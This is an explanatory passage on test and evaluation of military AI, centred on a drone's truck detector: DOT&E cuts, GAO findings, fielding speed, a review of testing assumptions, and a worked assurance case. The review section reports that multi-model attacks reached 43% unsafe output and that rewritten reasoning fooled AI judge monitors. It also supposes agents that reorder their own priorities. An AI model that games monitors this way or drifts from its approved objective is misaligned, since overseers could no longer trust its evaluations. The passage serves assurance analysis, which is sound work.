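No legal review can establish in advance that every future strike will be lawful, because that depends on who is near the target at the time and what the commander knows. Deception can also make an old review obsolete. If crews disguise army trucks as civilian lorries and engineers retrain the detector on pictures of the disguised trucks, the new version may endanger real lorries more than the one the lawyers approved, so reviewers should examine it again. States don't have to publish these reviews, so outsiders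 can rarely tell how much test evidence went into one.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, issued the manual and oversees how programmes follow it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. He argued that these functions made it harder to deliver good weapons quickly, and expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

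GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Staff who assess individual programmes told the auditors they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

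This is good evidence that the office can do less, but it doesn't show how much worse the weapons will be. The staff told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The staff are well placed to know, but they also have a stake in the matter. GAO didn't name any weapon that the changes had made worse, and it found that they had streamlined some processes.

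Any harm would be hard to see, because an office that looks less closely finds fewer faults. Suppose the programmes it oversees contain 20 serious faults. If reviewers used to find 15 of them and now find 8, reported faults fall by almost half even though the weapons have not changed.

Some programmes may escape close review. The Pentagon has a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier", for prototypes and equipment it wants in service soon. Staff worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid certain tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee such programmes. GAO also asked whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data, since the office relies on a contractor's.

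Public reporting also matters. Much of the recent criticism of missile-defence tests comes from the office's annual report. If such findings stay inside the government, Congress may still see them, but independent engineers can't check them and developers face less pressure to respond.

### Fielding fast or testing first

A slow test can do more harm than good against an opponent who repaints every few weeks. In the earlier model of the repainting cycle, two weeks of testing lowered average detection from about 58% to 54%, assuming untested updates worked as well as tested ones. US policy partly reflects this argument, since Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an autonomous weapon's algorithms on new data.

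Service also reveals failures that tests are too small to catch. Suppose the drone fails badly once in 10,000 flights. A test of 300 flights has about a 3% chance of showing this, while a fleet that makes 2,000 flights a week will have one such failure about every five weeks. The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook that many of the most serious failures are very rare and that complete testing before deployment is often impossible.

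Whether it is acceptable to discover a fault after fielding depends on the harm the fault causes. A drone that loses its way and lands in a field can reveal a fault with little harm, while one that attacks an ambulance does serious harm before the fault is found. Every drone with the same update has the same fault, so a bad update can affect the whole fleet in a day.

Careful review before a test can find many problems that the mandatory safety processes missed. The guidebook describes a team that examined an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network shortly before its flight tests, after the aircraft had been through those processes. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that passing the required checks is weak evidence that few problems remain.

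Fast updating also works only if someone records the results, which Patriot crews in the Gulf War didn't routinely do.

Some engineering methods reduce the conflict. Testers can run every update on stored pictures of old countermeasures in a few hours and save field trials for larger changes. The guidebook also recommends code isolation, keeping safety-critical software separate so that a change elsewhere doesn't require retesting everything. A runtime monitor that confines the drone to a permitted area can stay unchanged while engineers retrain the recogniser. But if the drone chooses its own targets, the recogniser is also safety-critical, and it needs changing most often. The manual calls for being able to restore an earlier version when an update goes wrong, although the earlier version may be no better against new paint.

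The case for speed is therefore strongest when an operator confirms each target and the force records what happens. Cutting tests is much harder to defend for a drone that attacks by itself near civilians, because an error there does more harm than missing a truck. The argument about repainting supports faster testing at least as well as it supports less testing. More testers and better automated tools would shorten the test cycle, but the cuts at the test office make it harder to add testers.

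### What 240 test practices take for granted

Richard and colleagues examined 26 documents, mainly from the United States, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists, whom they chose through personal contacts.

Because their subject is AI agents, the last column of this table applies their list to the truck detector only by analogy.

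| Assumption | How an AI agent can break it | The truck detector |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | It makes up new sequences of actions | Mostly holds, because the detector only marks trucks |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses which sources to consult | Fails, because enemy crews choose what the camera sees |
| The connected systems stay the same | It gains tools or new subagents after approval | Holds until someone adds a sensor or data link |
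| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Small early differences grow with each step | Holds on a range, but crews learn between real attacks |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes it without a new software version | Fails when the trucks change |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its own priorities | Holds |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents act on each other's output | Doubtful if the drone combines several sensors |
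| An operator can supervise the system | It acts too fast or too often to check | Depends on how many drones each operator watches |

An agent can break these assumptions even when no enemy interferes. Suppose it tracks ships and passes a record of both sightings and its own guesses from one watch to the next. After a week, it may behave differently from the agent that passed the test. Nobody has changed the software, so no rule triggers a retest.

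Testing a system's parts separately can give badly misleading results. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by using two AI models together, although each had complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Testers also increasingly use one AI model to judge the recorded steps of another, and these judges can be wrong. A study in the review found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions could raise the judge's false positives by up to 90%. An enemy who can influence those records might therefore distort the test results as well as deceive the system.

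The review concludes that the documented methods can't support broad claims about such a system's behavior. If the methods mature, they may support narrower claims, such as that an agent is reliable for one role in a stated setting, that a separate check blocks certain actions, or that the agent's results vary from run to run only within known limits. Some of the evidence can only be gathered once the system is in service, so the decision to field it has to stay open to revision.

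The list of assumptions is better supported than the judgement about how badly they fail, because Richard and colleagues inferred the failures from descriptions of agents and test methods and ran no tests of their own. They also point out that secret programmes, or skilled testers whose methods aren't publicly documented, may already have solved some of these problems. They didn't assess ways to restore the eighth assumption, human supervision, on which much official reassurance depends.

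### A short assurance case for the truck detector

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weakest part for agents, and it is for the truck detector too. The evidence is that the detector found 95% of the trucks in the test, but no argument yet connects this to the claim that it will find 95% of the trucks in the war.

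Suppose testers start with a narrower claim, that the detector finds at least 80% of enemy trucks that are plain green, netted, striped or swirled. The claim covers only summer daylight, the roads of one valley, one model of camera and ranges under two kilometres. The testers run 100 independent trials for each appearance and require the detector to find the truck in at least 87 of them, because a detector with a true rate of exactly 80% would do that only about 5% of the time.

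| Appearance | Trucks found out of 100 | Supports "at least 80%"? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain green | 96 | Yes |
| Standard net | 90 | Yes |
| Stripes | 88 | Yes |
| Swirls | 83 | No |

The detector may well find more than 80% of swirled trucks, but these trials don't show that it does. If its true rate is 83%, the testers would need about 500 trials to have an even chance of showing that the rate is above 80%. They drop swirls from the claim. The 5% risk applies to each appearance separately, so the risk that at least one of the other three passed by luck could be as high as 15%.

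The Department of Defense advises engineers to record possible objections to each claim, which specialists call defeaters, along with their answers. The testers' case might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Valley roads in summer daylight | Trials at randomly chosen sites on similar roads, compared with drone pictures of the valley | The test sites have no burned vehicles or shell craters |
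| One camera, under two kilometres | Trials at several distances with the camera used in service | Lenses in service get scratched and dirty |
| Three listed appearances | 100 trials of each, with paint copied from photographs | The copies may differ from the enemy's paint in colour or shine |
| At most 2% false alarms | 12 marks in 1,000 scenes without an enemy truck, for an upper limit of 1.9% | The scenes contain no dummies, so the claim excludes them |
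| The enemy has no copy of the program | No drone known to be lost intact | Crews may have captured one unnoticed |
| No weapon release outside the permitted area | A proof about the runtime monitor | The position error may exceed the margin |

The commander also needs to know what share of enemy trucks the claim covers. If 90% of them have one of the three listed appearances, the detector should find at least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of all trucks, even if it misses all the rest. If the commander can accept 60%, at least 75% of the trucks must have a listed appearance. The testers can therefore state in advance that the case no longer supports the commander's plan if more than a quarter of the trucks have other appearances.

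They also need a check on the detector itself. Every two weeks, a second team could find 50 trucks with the listed appearances without seeing the detector's marks, then count how many the detector had marked. If the count is 34 or fewer, the claim lapses. A detector that still finds 80% of such trucks would fail this check about 3% of the time, while one that had dropped to 60% would fail about 90% of the time.

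Each event that cancels the claim needs a named person who must act:

| Event | Who acts | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of trucks have an unlisted appearance | Intelligence officer | Warn the commander and send pictures to the testers |
| The check finds 34 or fewer of 50 | Unit commander | Have operators search the full video themselves |
| Engineers change the program or the camera | Programme manager | Rerun the stored pictures and repeat the affected trials |
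| The enemy may have an intact drone | Unit commander | Report the loss, so that a red team can attack the program with full access |
| Six months pass, or snow falls | Head of the test team | Run new trials or let the claim lapse |

The commander may keep flying the drones after a claim lapses if he or she decides that a detector of unknown quality is still better than none. But the force should settle beforehand what changes when a claim lapses. For example, drones might go on reporting trucks but not attack without an operator's confirmation. Otherwise people who need the drones will be tempted to carry on as before. They will also be tempted not to look for new paint. The six-month limit guards against this because it takes effect even if nobody reports anything.
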